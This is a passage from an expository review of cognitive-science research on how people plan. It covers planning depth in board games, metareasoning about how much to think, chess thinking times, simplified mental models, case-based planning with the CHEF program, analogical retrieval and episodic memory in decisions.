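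The more useful checks relied on data that weren't used to fit the model. If people search roughly as the model does, they should take longer over positions where it builds a bigger tree. They did, but the average correlation was only 0.35, so tree size explains perhaps an eighth of the variation in thinking time. People should also look at the squares the model searches. In a separate experiment with ten players, the correlation between where people looked and where the model searched averaged 0.54. The squares on the model's best line of play, up to seven moves ahead, helped predict where people looked, although the first few moves mattered most.

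Eye movements also supported the idea of lapses. When a player missed an obvious winning or blocking move, she usually had not looked at that square.

### How depth grows with practice

In a two-player game, a ply is one move by one player, so a move and the reply to it make two plies. Van Opheusden and colleagues defined planning depth as the length, in plies, of the line of best play at the end of the model's search. A depth of five means imagining three of one's own moves and two of the opponent's replies.

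Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in total, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers credited 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' weights for the different patterns did not improve. The players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning deeper just by taking more time.

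The same trend appeared outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app, estimated depth rose by a little under one ply between the first twenty games and the last twenty. These players also got better at judging positions, perhaps because they had started out worse at it.

Deeper planning doesn't always help. When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated depth rose with the time available, which is some evidence that the measure tracks real thinking. But they didn't play better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

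van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experience makes people quicker at recognising the patterns that matter, which leaves time to examine more positions. In a memory test, experienced players reproduced one three-in-a-row correctly 84% of the time, compared with 42% for newcomers. If this explanation is right, better memory for patterns is part of what makes deeper search possible. Psychologists have had a long argument about the same question in chess masters.

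### Playing a game for the first time

Most of these players had played dozens of games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a game is new to them. The study had more than 1,000 participants and used 121 two-player board games, almost all of which the participants had never seen. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. In some, only diagonal lines counted, and in others the first player to complete a line lost.

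Their model, called the Intuitive Gamer, looks one step ahead. It gives each legal move the score

score = 2^a + 2^b + 2^(1 − d),

where a is the length of the line the move would build, b is roughly the length of the opponent's line it would block, and d is the distance from the centre of the board on a scale from 0 to 1. Winning moves get a bonus, and blocking usually counts for slightly less than building. In four-in-a-row, for example, completing a line earns 2^5 = 32 points and blocking a line that is about to be completed earns 2^4 = 16. The model then chooses at random, with higher-scoring moves much more likely. It never imagines the opponent's reply, but the blocking term makes it respond to obvious threats anyway.

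In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated how likely it was to end in a draw, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The model estimates the same probabilities by playing the game against itself six times and counting the results. Collins and colleagues combined the two estimates into an expected payoff for the first player, and measured how well each model accounted for the differences between games in people's average estimates.

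| Model | Share of the differences explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| One step ahead (Intuitive Gamer) | 0.81 |
| About five plies ahead (Expert Gamer) | 0.65 |
| Much heavier search by simulated play | 0.60 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

No model could be expected to do much better than an R² of 0.81, because the estimates from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half with an R² of only 0.82.

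The figure of six games is inferred from how much people's estimates differed. The more games each person imagines, the closer their estimates should be, and five to seven games per person gave about the right spread. The figure is rough because people may also disagree when they judge moves differently or misread the rules, and it falls to about four if they sometimes stop a simulation early. Participants also had to spend at least a minute on each game and could try out moves on a practice board, so they may have done some of the simulation on screen instead of in their heads.

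These R² values describe judgements that people made before playing. To study actual moves, Collins and colleagues had 302 people play each other once at each of several new games. They compared models by the probability each gave to the 9,892 moves people made. On a typical move, the one-step model gave the person's choice about 1.7 times the probability that the five-ply model did, and about twice the probability that random choice would. It fit most players and most games best. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, the one game everybody already knew, and on games where completing a line meant losing. Late in a game, when few squares were left, deeper models did about as well as the one-step model.

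### One step or five?

The two studies of board games seem to disagree about how far people look ahead. The most obvious explanation is that their players differed in experience. Collins and colleagues studied people's first attempt at a game, while van Opheusden and colleagues mostly studied people who had played their game many times, and found that they looked further ahead with practice. A newcomer has to work out what a good position looks like, so it makes sense to spend little effort imagining positions many moves away. The weaker results for tic-tac-toe also fit this explanation.

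Experience probably isn't the full explanation, because the players in the practice experiment already had an estimated depth of about five in their first session. That session included half an hour of play, but that seems a short time to go from one ply to five.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how the models work. van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to each player separately and included lapses and noise, so that even a deep search could make human-like mistakes. Collins and colleagues gave their deeper model a fixed amount of search and did not adjust it to each player. Its poor fit shows that newcomers don't reliably search five plies ahead, but they may sometimes look two or three plies ahead and miss things.

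The estimated depth of five is also probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies had found lower numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that their model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision has settled, whereas people stop more sensibly. The estimate fell when they added a rule for stopping once further search was unlikely to matter, though they couldn't tell from people's choices exactly how strict the rule should be. Noise also adds up along each line, so a depth of five means a fairly definite plan for the first few moves and a looser idea of the rest.

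### Different searches, same choices

Similar doubts apply to pruning. In the box task, the model treats everything beyond a pruned branch as worth nothing. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) proposes a planner that searches the parts of the tree where more thought is most likely to be useful, and uses stored values from past experience for the rest. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a related scheme called plan-until-habit, which searches to a certain depth and relies on habit beyond it. They report that this scheme reproduces several results from the box task, including the effect of large gains and losses on which branches people explore.

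Huys and colleagues had tried something similar in 2012, giving pruned branches the values people had learned from experience, but this did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. So the box task neither clearly favours the newer accounts nor rules them out. The difference matters because the newer accounts give memory a much larger role. In the original account, a person who stops at a large loss has failed to look further, whereas in the newer ones she may remember roughly what usually comes next and judge that working it out isn't worth the effort.

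Comparisons of planning depth between people are more reliable than any single estimate of depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues repeated their analysis with many versions of the model, changing how it pruned, stopped or judged positions. Stronger players planned deeper in every version where depth could vary.

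## Deciding how much to plan

Collins and colleagues found that people playing a board game for the first time usually look one step ahead. Perhaps they can't look further, or don't think it is worth the effort. Researchers can't tell which from the moves alone. They also need some idea of how much thought is worth giving to a position, to compare with how much people actually give it.

Metareasoning is deciding how much to think, and about what, before acting. Computer scientists developed the theory to stop game programs from wasting time on moves that didn't matter. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea in chess to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1968 that a program should choose its calculations by how much they were likely to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out this proposal in detail from the late 1980s.

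### What one more thought is worth

Thinking has no effect on the world until somebody acts on it, so its value lies in leading to a better action. For a single step of thought, Hay and colleagues' formula amounts to

value of a step = E[value of the best option afterwards] − value of the best option now − cost of the step,

where E means the average over everything the step might reveal.

Suppose the visitor with a free Saturday is choosing between a market and an island. She knows what markets are like and gives this one 10 points. Her estimate for the island is 8, but she hasn't thought about the ferry times or where she would have lunch. Working out the ferry times is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate by 8 points, while working out lunch will raise or lower it by 1. Either step takes time and effort worth 1 point to her.

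| What she thinks about | Best option now | Best option afterwards, on average | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry times, first | 10 | 13 | +2 |
| Lunch, after good news about the ferry | 16 | 16 | −1 |
| Lunch, after bad news about the ferry | 10 | 10 | −1 |

If the ferry times are good, the island is worth 16 points and she goes there. If they are bad, it is worth 0 and she goes to the market for 10. The average is 13, which is 3 better than choosing the market straight away, so checking the ferry times is worthwhile. She should then stop planning, because lunch can only change the island's value to 15 or 17 if the times are good, or to −1 or 1 if they are bad, and neither would change where she goes.

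Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, built a program for the board game Othello on this principle. It repeatedly takes the search step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then makes the move that looks best. It ignores any position that could not change its choice of move. The program won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six plies ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined.

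One weakness of the formula is that it evaluates only one step at a time. Suppose the visitor's first estimate for the island is 0, and that the ferry and lunch could each move it up or down by 9 points. Neither alone can lift the island above the market, so a planner using the formula never starts thinking. But there is a one in four chance that both turn out well and the island is worth 18. If she thinks about the ferry first, and about lunch only if the ferry turns out well, she gains 2 points on average, while the thinking uses up 1.5. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald admitted that the one-step assumption was untenable in general, although their own Othello program did well with it. Their fuller definition, as given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), counts the benefit of taking a step and then continuing to think as well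 as possible.

That definition is much harder to use, because the planner must now plan her thinking as well as her Saturday. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, though some metareasoning can still be better than none. Hay and colleagues show that even a planner with perfect metareasoning can spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth. This can happen when two options are close and the evidence keeps cancelling out, because one more look can seem worthwhile each time.

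Psychologists use this theory to study people through a method called resource-rational analysis. They specify what mental steps a person can take and how much time and effort each one takes, work out the best strategy under those limits, and compare it with what people do. A resource-rational planner makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation, so she often settles for a plan worse than the best one available.

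### Making each step of planning visible

To compare people's planning with the best strategy, researchers need a record of what people considered. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a way to trace planning as it happens. Four larger experiments, published in 2022, took a similar approach. People had to uncover the payoffs of possible future steps, so researchers could see which steps they considered.

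In the first experiment, 95 people chose a three-step route for a cartoon spider to take through a web. Each place in the web hid a payoff of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Clicking a place revealed its payoff, but people could click only next to the start or next to a place they had already uncovered, and they had to wait three seconds after each click. They could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked. There were only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so researchers could learn little about how someone planned from their route alone.

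The web was small enough that the researchers could compute the best clicking strategy for any cost per click. This strategy is mostly best-first search, as in the four-in-a-row model, and it stops once the best route is well ahead of the next best. People did much the same, clicking on a route that was currently the best, or tied for best, 81.5% of the time. The figure was 51.7% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the optimal strategy, depending on the cost. On average, people earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned.

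They were less good at knowing when to stop. The size of the best route's lead affected their decision to stop less than half as strongly as it should have.

The second experiment moved the large payoffs around to test whether following the best-looking route was just a habit that happened to suit this web. People chose between four routes of five steps each. When the large payoffs came first, the best strategy was to check the start of every route. When they came last, most places gained or lost people 1 point, but each route ended in a gain of 20 or a loss of 40, so the best strategy was to follow one route to its end before looking at another. People changed their order of search to suit each arrangement. When the large payoffs came last, they clicked past small losses to see how the route ended, so people don't always stop exploring a route when it starts badly.

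In the third experiment people could click anywhere, and when the large payoffs came last, most started at the end and worked backwards. But they generally preferred to search forwards, even when this wasn't optimal. When payoffs were the same size everywhere, 92% of their clicks were on places whose predecessor they had already uncovered, compared with 76% for the optimal strategy. This reduced their overall payoff only slightly. People showed the same preference in the fourth experiment, where they planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They departed from forward order in only 7% of their searches, mostly when doing so was useful.

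The optimal model, with this preference added where clicks were unrestricted, predicted people's clicks better than combinations of familiar shortcuts in seven of the eight environments. That is impressive for a model with one main adjustable number, the cost of a click. But it doesn't explain how people find such good strategies. The one-step formula is an unlikely explanation, because it earned less than people did and predicted their clicks poorly. The task also made planning easier than it usually is. The screen kept the payoffs people had uncovered visible, so they didn't have to remember them, and they got dozens of rounds with immediate feedback, which few people get when planning a career.

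### When chess players stop to think

Chess players have to keep future positions in their heads, and because they play on a clock, time spent thinking about one move leaves less for later ones. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to find the best move from a search one ply deep and the best move from a search about fifteen plies deep. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves in the player's chance of winning, as estimated by the deeper search.

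In one example, a shallow search selects a queen move that captures a pawn. A deeper search finds that this move takes the queen away from its king and lets the opponent force checkmate, so the extra thinking is very valuable. In another position, both searches select the same capture, so the extra thinking has no benefit.

Players spent longer on moves where thinking had a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from nothing to 40 percentage points, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the player's starting time in both cases. The link was stronger among better players in every time format, though only modestly. This pattern could be an artifact, because Stockfish's shallow move might resemble a strong player's first instinct more than a weak player's. Russek and colleagues used a program trained to imitate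 lower-rated players instead, and the pattern remained.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before she has thought, but she might sense that two or three moves look about equally good and that she is unsure of them. When Russek and colleagues estimated the benefit from this uncertainty, the estimate matched thinking times better. Players slowed down in uncertain positions even when their first idea was right.

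They also used the results of the games to calculate how a player's chance of winning falls as her clock runs down. They compared positions of equal strength and left out those where the opponent was also short of time. The loss grows faster than the time spent, and it depends on how much time is left. If players think only as long as the expected improvement outweighs this loss, their thinking time should rise with the benefit of thinking, but by less and less, and real players' times followed this pattern.

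Other parts of the pattern fit less well. Given the measured disadvantage of using up time, players should speed up steadily as their clocks run down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. They also played at different speeds in different time formats, even with the same time left and the same benefit to gain. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each format and reuse it, which would mean that people rely partly on memory even to decide how long to think.

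### Looking further when the puzzle demands it

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) used a phone game to test directly how far ahead people plan, rather than how long they think. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem without visiting any point twice. They could solve the easiest puzzles by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and players had to plan up to eight gems ahead to avoid it.

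The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, each looking a different number of gems ahead, from one to eight. They compared each version with the paths people took before they first backed up. In puzzles that required looking one gem ahead, people's paths most resembled those of the one-gem planner, and the same pattern held at every depth up to eight. Someone who always planned three gems ahead would have matched the three-gem planner in every puzzle.

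These gems are not comparable to plies in a board game, because the whole grid was visible, there was no opponent, and collecting one gem could take several steps. The analysis also covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and they were probably keener than average. A match in paths also doesn't explain how a player knows in advance that a puzzle needs five gems of planning. She may begin with the obvious path and look further only when she sees that it runs into a corner. Whatever method players used, each person's planning depth was not fixed, but greater depth was harder to sustain, since people solved fewer puzzles as the required depth rose.

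### Planning with a simpler picture

So far, planners have saved effort by examining fewer futures. They can also simplify each imagined future by leaving things out. Someone crossing a cluttered kitchen to reach the kettle needs to notice the chair in her way, but can ignore the one behind the door.

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) questioned the standard assumption that people start with a complete picture of a task and save effort only in how they search for a plan. Participants planned a route to a goal through a grid maze with a cross-shaped block in the middle and several L-shaped walls. In one experiment, the walls then disappeared, and participants had to follow their plan from memory and say where a particular wall had been. In others, the walls appeared only when participants moved the cursor over them.

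Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan using the set of walls that best balances a good route against having few things to keep in mind. A wall across the best route is worth including because a plan that ignores it will fail. Including a wall in a far corner adds effort without improving the plan. The proposal predicts fairly well which walls people remember.

It is harder to see how anyone could choose the set this way. To know which walls she can safely ignore, a planner would have to compare her simplified plan with the plan she would have made using all of them, which requires the work she was trying to avoid. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a model that avoids this problem. It starts with only the traveller, the goal and the central cross. It plans a route as if the other walls did not exist,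 then simulates following it, checking the next step against the real maze. When a wall is in the way, the model adds that wall to its simplified maze and plans again from there. It gradually drops walls that haven't mattered for a while.

The just-in-time model and the older model by Ho and colleagues predicted people's memory for walls about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Their accuracy differed more in the hidden-wall experiments. In two of these, the just-in-time model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with what people did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model.

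Chen and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a task where people predicted which of five buckets a falling ball would land in. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that made no difference to the final bucket, so a planner who kept only what mattered to the answer would leave them out. People remembered these obstacles well, as the just-in-time model predicted (a correlation of 0.84), while the older model predicted nearly the reverse (−0.65). So people keep whatever they ran into while imagining, rather than the ideal simplification. This takes little effort and is usually good enough. In both tasks the scene contained few objects and stayed in view while people were thinking, so it is less clear how this would work for a plan about next month.

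### Can this kind of theory be wrong?

One worry about resource-rational explanations is that they can be made to fit any behaviour. If the visitor doesn't check the ferry, a theorist can say that she would give up more than 3 points to avoid thinking. If she worries about lunch after the ferry has settled the matter, he can say she enjoys planning. If he can choose how much she dislikes or enjoys thinking to suit each case, almost any behaviour counts as optimal, and calling it optimal tells us nothing about her.

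The best reply is to set the penalty for thinking first, and then look at the behaviour. Russek and colleagues note that most earlier research assumed such a penalty without measuring it. They estimated theirs from win rates, without using the players' thinking times, so the predicted pattern could have failed to appear. They still needed one arbitrary number to convert Stockfish's calculating time into human time, and they claimed to explain only the general shape of the results.

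Researchers can also answer this objection by predicting what people will do in new situations. The clicking experiments estimated the cost of a click from each person's behaviour, which gives the theory some freedom to fit the data. But that cost alone can't explain why a person would search from the end when large payoffs come last and from the beginning when they come first. The theory predicted that switch from how the payoffs were arranged.

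The preference for searching forwards is a weaker point. The researchers added it to their model because people departed from the optimal strategy, and critics should distrust that kind of repair. It helped again in the road-trip task, where the optimal model was no longer the best predictor without it. The preference has sensible explanations, such as that imagining what an action leads to is easier than imagining what could have led to a given result. But until somebody measures that difficulty separately, the preference only describes what people do. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of how best to search when the limit is the size of memory rather than a penalty on each step.

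Some behaviour is also hard to explain with the theory. In the box task, people kept pruning after large losses even in the group where doing so hurt their results most. A fixed reflex may take less effort than working out when to prune, which could reconcile this result with the theory, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

### Shallow planning as a choice

If the account is roughly right, a person who plans one step ahead may be able to plan five. She may have judged that the other four weren't worth the effort, or she may just act as if she had, since none of these theories requires people to actually calculate this. Players in the gem game went to the nearest gem when that was enough and planned further when it wasn't. A researcher who had given them only the easy puzzles would have measured a planning depth of one and might have mistaken it for their limit.

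Not every shallow plan is a wise one, however. People also stop planning because they lose track or don't realise that there is more to find. Researchers can test for this by changing how worthwhile it is to think further, for example by offering more time or setting a puzzle in which the obvious move fails, and checking whether people's planning changes. If someone still looks only one step ahead when she has plenty of time and knows that a second step would win her the game, she is probably unable to plan further, rather than choosing not to.

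## Planning from remembered cases

A person who looks only one step ahead may still have a good plan for the next ten steps if she remembers what she did in a similar situation. Case-based planning means making a plan by recalling an old one from a similar situation and adapting it. Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, gives the example of an architect who starts a new design by recalling earlier ones and changing them to suit the client, rather than going back to first principles and trying every combination of parts.

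A case is a memory of one occasion. The visitor can follow a routine, such as finding a market and then having a long lunch, without remembering any particular Saturday.

### A program that cooks from memory

Hammond's program CHEF invents Szechwan recipes by finding a single old recipe that meets as many of the user's requirements as possible, and then changing it. The table shows one run, in which the user wants a stir-fry with beef and broccoli.

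| Step | What CHEF does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Lists the goals (stir-fry, beef, broccoli) and checks for past failures with similar goals, finding none | Memory of failures |
| Retrieve | Finds a recipe for beef with green beans | Memory of recipes |
| Adapt | Replaces the beans with broccoli, adds a step for chopping it and adjusts the cooking time | Rules about ingredients |
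| Test | Simulates the cooking and finds that the broccoli is soggy | Rules about how food behaves |
| Repair | Works out why, and cooks the broccoli separately | The same rules, plus general repair strategies |
| Store | Files the new recipe under its goals and under the problem it avoids | The explanation of the failure |

Retrieval ends at the second row and gives CHEF a marinade and an order of steps that it would otherwise have to work out. But the adapted recipe fries the beef and broccoli together for three minutes, which spoils the broccoli.

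CHEF traces the problem back through the simulated cooking. The beef has released 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, and broccoli stays crisp only in a dry pan. CHEF has three general strategies for this kind of side effect. It can split the step in two, cook the beef in a way that produces no liquid, or add something that removes the liquid. It has no way to do the last two here, so it splits the step, frying the broccoli alone for three minutes, taking it out, frying the beef for three minutes, and returning the broccoli for the last half minute. This involves some search, but only among a few changes to one recipe.

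CHEF also learns from the failure by generalising the warning from beef and broccoli to any meat with any crisp vegetable. When a user later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts the problem before it searches for a recipe. It then adapts the beef and broccoli recipe instead of one for chicken with green beans, which looks like a closer match. Because CHEF stored the result of its earlier reasoning, its first version of the new recipe already puts the snow peas into the pan separately.

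CHEF could always find the cause of a failure because Hammond used the same rules to simulate the cooking and to explain what went wrong. Finding the cause is harder for a human cook, who may blame soggy broccoli on the wrong thing and remember the wrong lesson.

### Is adapting a plan easier than making one?

Changing an existing plan is not guaranteed to take less work than starting again. Nebel and Koehler (1993) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that modifying an old plan is no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, meaning on the hardest problems of a given size. This holds even if the old and new problems differ by a single goal.

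If there were a quick method for adapting any plan to one extra goal, a planner with twenty goals could start with none, for which doing nothing is a valid plan, and add them one at a time. After twenty quick adaptations she would have a plan for all twenty, so planning from scratch would be quick too. As far as anyone knows, planning from scratch is sometimes unavoidably slow, so some adaptations must be slow as well.

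A remembered plan can be hard to adapt because a small change to the problem can require a large change to the plan. In the river puzzle, Medium and Small together weigh exactly 200 pounds, the most the boat can hold. If Small gains one pound, no two men can cross together and the puzzle has no solution, so remembering the old solution wouldn't help.

Nebel and Koehler showed that for some kinds of problem, keeping as much of the old plan as possible is harder than making a new plan, because the planner has to find a plan that works and also prove that no other working plan would keep more of the old one.

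She also has to match the old situation to the new one. If each has eight blocks, there are 40,320 ways to pair them up. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that finding the best match is hard in general, and noted that one existing program tried every pairing.

Nebel and Koehler's experiments suggest that the time spent on matching matters in practice. Earlier tests of a program called PRIAR had shown that reusing plans saved 30% to 90% of planning time, but those figures left out matching. When Nebel and Koehler tested another program and included matching, reuse was always slower than planning from scratch for stacking blocks. It was faster for handling e-mail, where the program had fewer pairings to consider because a message can't be matched with a mailbox.

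A worst-case result doesn't show that reusing plans is usually a bad idea, because the bad cases may be rare. Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some areas. They mention manufacturers who adapt the production plan for one product to make a similar one, which works because similar designs need similar plans. Cooking is probably like this too. So whether planning from cases helps depends partly on whether similar problems need similar plans, and partly on how easily the planner can find the right case.

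### People often miss the case they need

People are surprisingly bad at finding the right case. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

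Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. He divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads, so that they all reach the fortress together. The story contains the solution to the medical problem, with soldiers in place of rays. The textbook chapter *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy* summarises the results of this experiment and a follow-up from 1983:

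| What people had | Share who solved the radiation problem |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 10% |
| The story about the general | 30% |
| The story and a hint to use it | 75–92% |

The story alone raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the story with the hint raised it by 65 to 82. So only about a quarter to a third of the people who could have benefited from the story did so without the hint. The rest had the right case in memory and could adapt it, but didn't think of it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that a large gain from a hint means people have difficulty with retrieval. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly.

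The experiments may even make retrieval look easier than it normally is. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that in most studies of this kind, people get the new problem straight after the story, in the same room. Outside the lab, an architect may need to recall a building she designed ten years ago.

When people do think of an old case unprompted, they usually do so because it superficially resembles the new one. VanLehn describes experiments from 1984 and 1987 in which Ross taught people several methods for solving probability problems, each with an example about something like dice or exam scores. When a new problem resembled the example for the wrong method, people often used that method. A problem about dice reminded them of the earlier problem about dice, whether or not the two had the same mathematical structure.

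CHEF did better when it chose the beef recipe for a chicken dish, because Hammond had designed it to file recipes under the problems they avoid. People like those in Ross's experiments would probably have thought of the other chicken recipe. That habit is reasonable, since dishes with the same ingredients often need the same treatment. But it fails when similar-looking problems work differently, and it misses the connection between cases like the general and the doctor, which work the same way despite looking different.

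People can learn to get better at finding relevant cases. In follow-up experiments that Catrambone and Holyoak describe, participants compared stories and wrote down what they had in common. The better their descriptions captured the shared idea of forces converging on a target, the more likely they were to solve the radiation problem, with or without a hint. This fits the idea that an abstract description makes a case easier to find, although people who write good descriptions may just be better at solving problems.

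Having the problem in mind before meeting a useful case may also help. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles and later let them come across information relevant to the ones they had failed to solve. People used the information without being told that it was relevant. Someone stuck on a problem may notice a solution when she sees it, even if she would never have recalled it on her own.

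People don't always apply a relevant case correctly, even when they remember it. VanLehn cites studies in which people knew that an old problem was relevant but had trouble working out how its parts corresponded to those of the new one. People can also fail to consider relevant cases, as they often do when predicting how long their own projects will take.

### Letting memory do the looking ahead

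Memory can also help a planner judge where an option will lead. Corey Zhou, Deborah Talmi, Nathaniel Daw and Marcelo Mattar describe how this might work in *Episodic Retrieval for Model-Based Evaluation in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2024). In their model, a person facing a decision recalls what happened after similar situations and uses those memories to estimate how good each option is. The more often an event has followed such situations, the more likely the person is to recall it.

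In a simplified form, let M(s, s′) be the average number of times that state s′ has come after state s on past occasions, and let r(s′) be how good s′ is. The value of what comes after s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′).

The numbers M(s, s′) are called the successor representation. (The usual version counts distant states for less, which I ignore here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

If the chance of recalling s′ is M(s, s′) divided by T, where T is the sum of M(s, s′) over all later states, she doesn't have to do this sum. She can recall a few states, average how good they were, and multiply by T:

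V(s) ≈ T × average of r over the recalled states.

Suppose the visitor is about to board the ferry to the island. On past trips she always arrived in the village, which is worth 2 points to her, and half the time she went on to the beach, which is worth 8.

| Later state | Points | Average visits after the ferry | Chance of recalling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Beach | 8 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

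T is 1.5. If she recalls the village twice and the beach once, the average is 4 points, and her estimate for the trip is 1.5 × 4 = 6. A step-by-step calculation gives the same answer, since she is certain of 2 points and has an even chance of 8 more. But she recalls the beach directly, although it is two steps away, without having to work out that the ferry leads to the village and the village to the beach.

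The estimate is rough when she recalls very little, and with a single memory it would be either 3 or 12. It also depends on what she did in the past, which may differ from what she could do now. If she skipped the beach half the time only because she was tired, a planner who searched ahead would see that she can always go there, and that the trip is worth 10. But she can adjust quickly to some kinds of news. If she hears that the beach is closed, she can count it as 0 whenever she remembers it, and her estimate falls to 2 on average.

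The same model can also produce step-by-step simulation. After recalling one event, people tend to recall others that happened close to it in time, which psychologists call the contiguity effect. If each memory prompts the one that followed it, the visitor will think of the ferry, then the village, then the beach, and so imagine a future built from her memories. The evidence for this part of the model comes from simulations and mathematical derivations, which show that memory could work as a form of lookahead but not that people use it that way.

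### Do recalled episodes change what people choose?

Nicholas and Mattar (2026), in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision making via access to detailed events*, point out that people rarely know in advance which details of an experience will matter. Someone who has stored the whole event can go back for a detail when she needs it. A running average of how good each option has been might seem simpler to keep, but it doesn't preserve those details.

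Zhou, Daw and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally extended decision-making through episodic sampling*, tested this by waiting until people had seen everything before telling them what mattered. In the first experiment, people saw ten groceries with their prices, then had to estimate the total price of five of them, such as the packaged ones. Among the 134 people in the analysis, the true total of the items a person could recall explained 38% of the variation in estimates, while the true total of all five explained only 10%. The first and last of the five items affected the estimates most, and people also remembered those two best.

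In the second experiment, 84 people explored grids of pictured objects, each with a value for attack and a value for defence. They then learned which value counted and chose between two paths of four objects each. On average, they could recall only about two objects per path. A model that added up the objects a person was likely to recall, and used a fixed guess for the rest, predicted 75.85% of choices. A model with perfect memory predicted 61.95%, and a model that kept running totals predicted 57.91%.

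The recall model had some advantages in this comparison, because it used each person's own recall rates and had one adjustable number, while the others had none. The figures are also a little odd, because people chose the better path 69% of the time, so a model that always chooses it should have matched them about that often. The recall model would then still have come out ahead, but by less. People in this experiment chose between two paths they had already travelled, which is easier than putting together a new one.

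Other experiments prompt a particular memory and look for its effect. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bornstein and others, which found that reminders of past choices biased the decisions people made to earn rewards. In *Retrieving past experiences to inform novel decisions*, Fenneman, Malamut and Sanfey had people interact with four imaginary animals and then with four new ones, each of which shared a feature with exactly one of the originals. People relied on their experience with the similar animal when that experience was informative. When it wasn't, they drew on another memory related to the first one but not to the new animal.

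Fenneman and colleagues give the example of a diner choosing a meal. The menu reminds her of her last visit, when she disliked her food. That reminds her of her partner's dish, which looked like one she later enjoyed elsewhere, so she orders what her partner had. She is also searching, but through her past instead of through possible futures. People were slower to reach such indirect memories than direct ones, and less likely to reach them.

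### Planning without episodic memory

If people build imagined futures from memories, those who can't form or recall memories of events should have trouble imagining the future. Biderman, Bakkour and Shohamy, in *What Are Memories For?*, review studies of patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for episodic memory. The first hint came from K.C., a patient with severe amnesia who could give no details when asked what he would be doing the next day.

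Later studies found something similar in other patients, who described imagined future events, such as a birthday party next year, in less detail than healthy people did. Brain scans of healthy people show that remembering a past event and imagining a future one activate overlapping regions, including the hippocampus. But Biderman and colleagues note that at least one study of patients found conflicting results. Sparse descriptions are also hard to interpret, because a patient might imagine a scene well but lose track while describing it. K.C.'s damage extended beyond the hippocampus, so we can't tell from his case which part of the brain was responsible.

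Studies of decisions give a mixed picture as well. In one task, players first choose A or B, and each choice usually leads to its own pair of options but occasionally to the other pair. Suppose a player chooses A, lands by chance on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. If she understands the task, she should now be more inclined to choose B, but if she just repeats whatever was rewarded, she will choose A again. Patients with hippocampal damage relied more on repeating rewarded choices and less on understanding the task, yet they won about as much as healthy people. The difference in strategy came mostly from patients who had had surgery on the right side of the brain.

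Patients also weigh immediate rewards against later ones much as other people do, so amnesia doesn't leave them indifferent to the future. Healthy people become more willing to wait for a larger sum if they first imagine spending it. In one study, imagining this didn't help the patients wait, but in another it helped several when the researchers used cues from the patients' own lives. When patients chose between foods, their choices matched their stated preferences, but they took much longer to decide.

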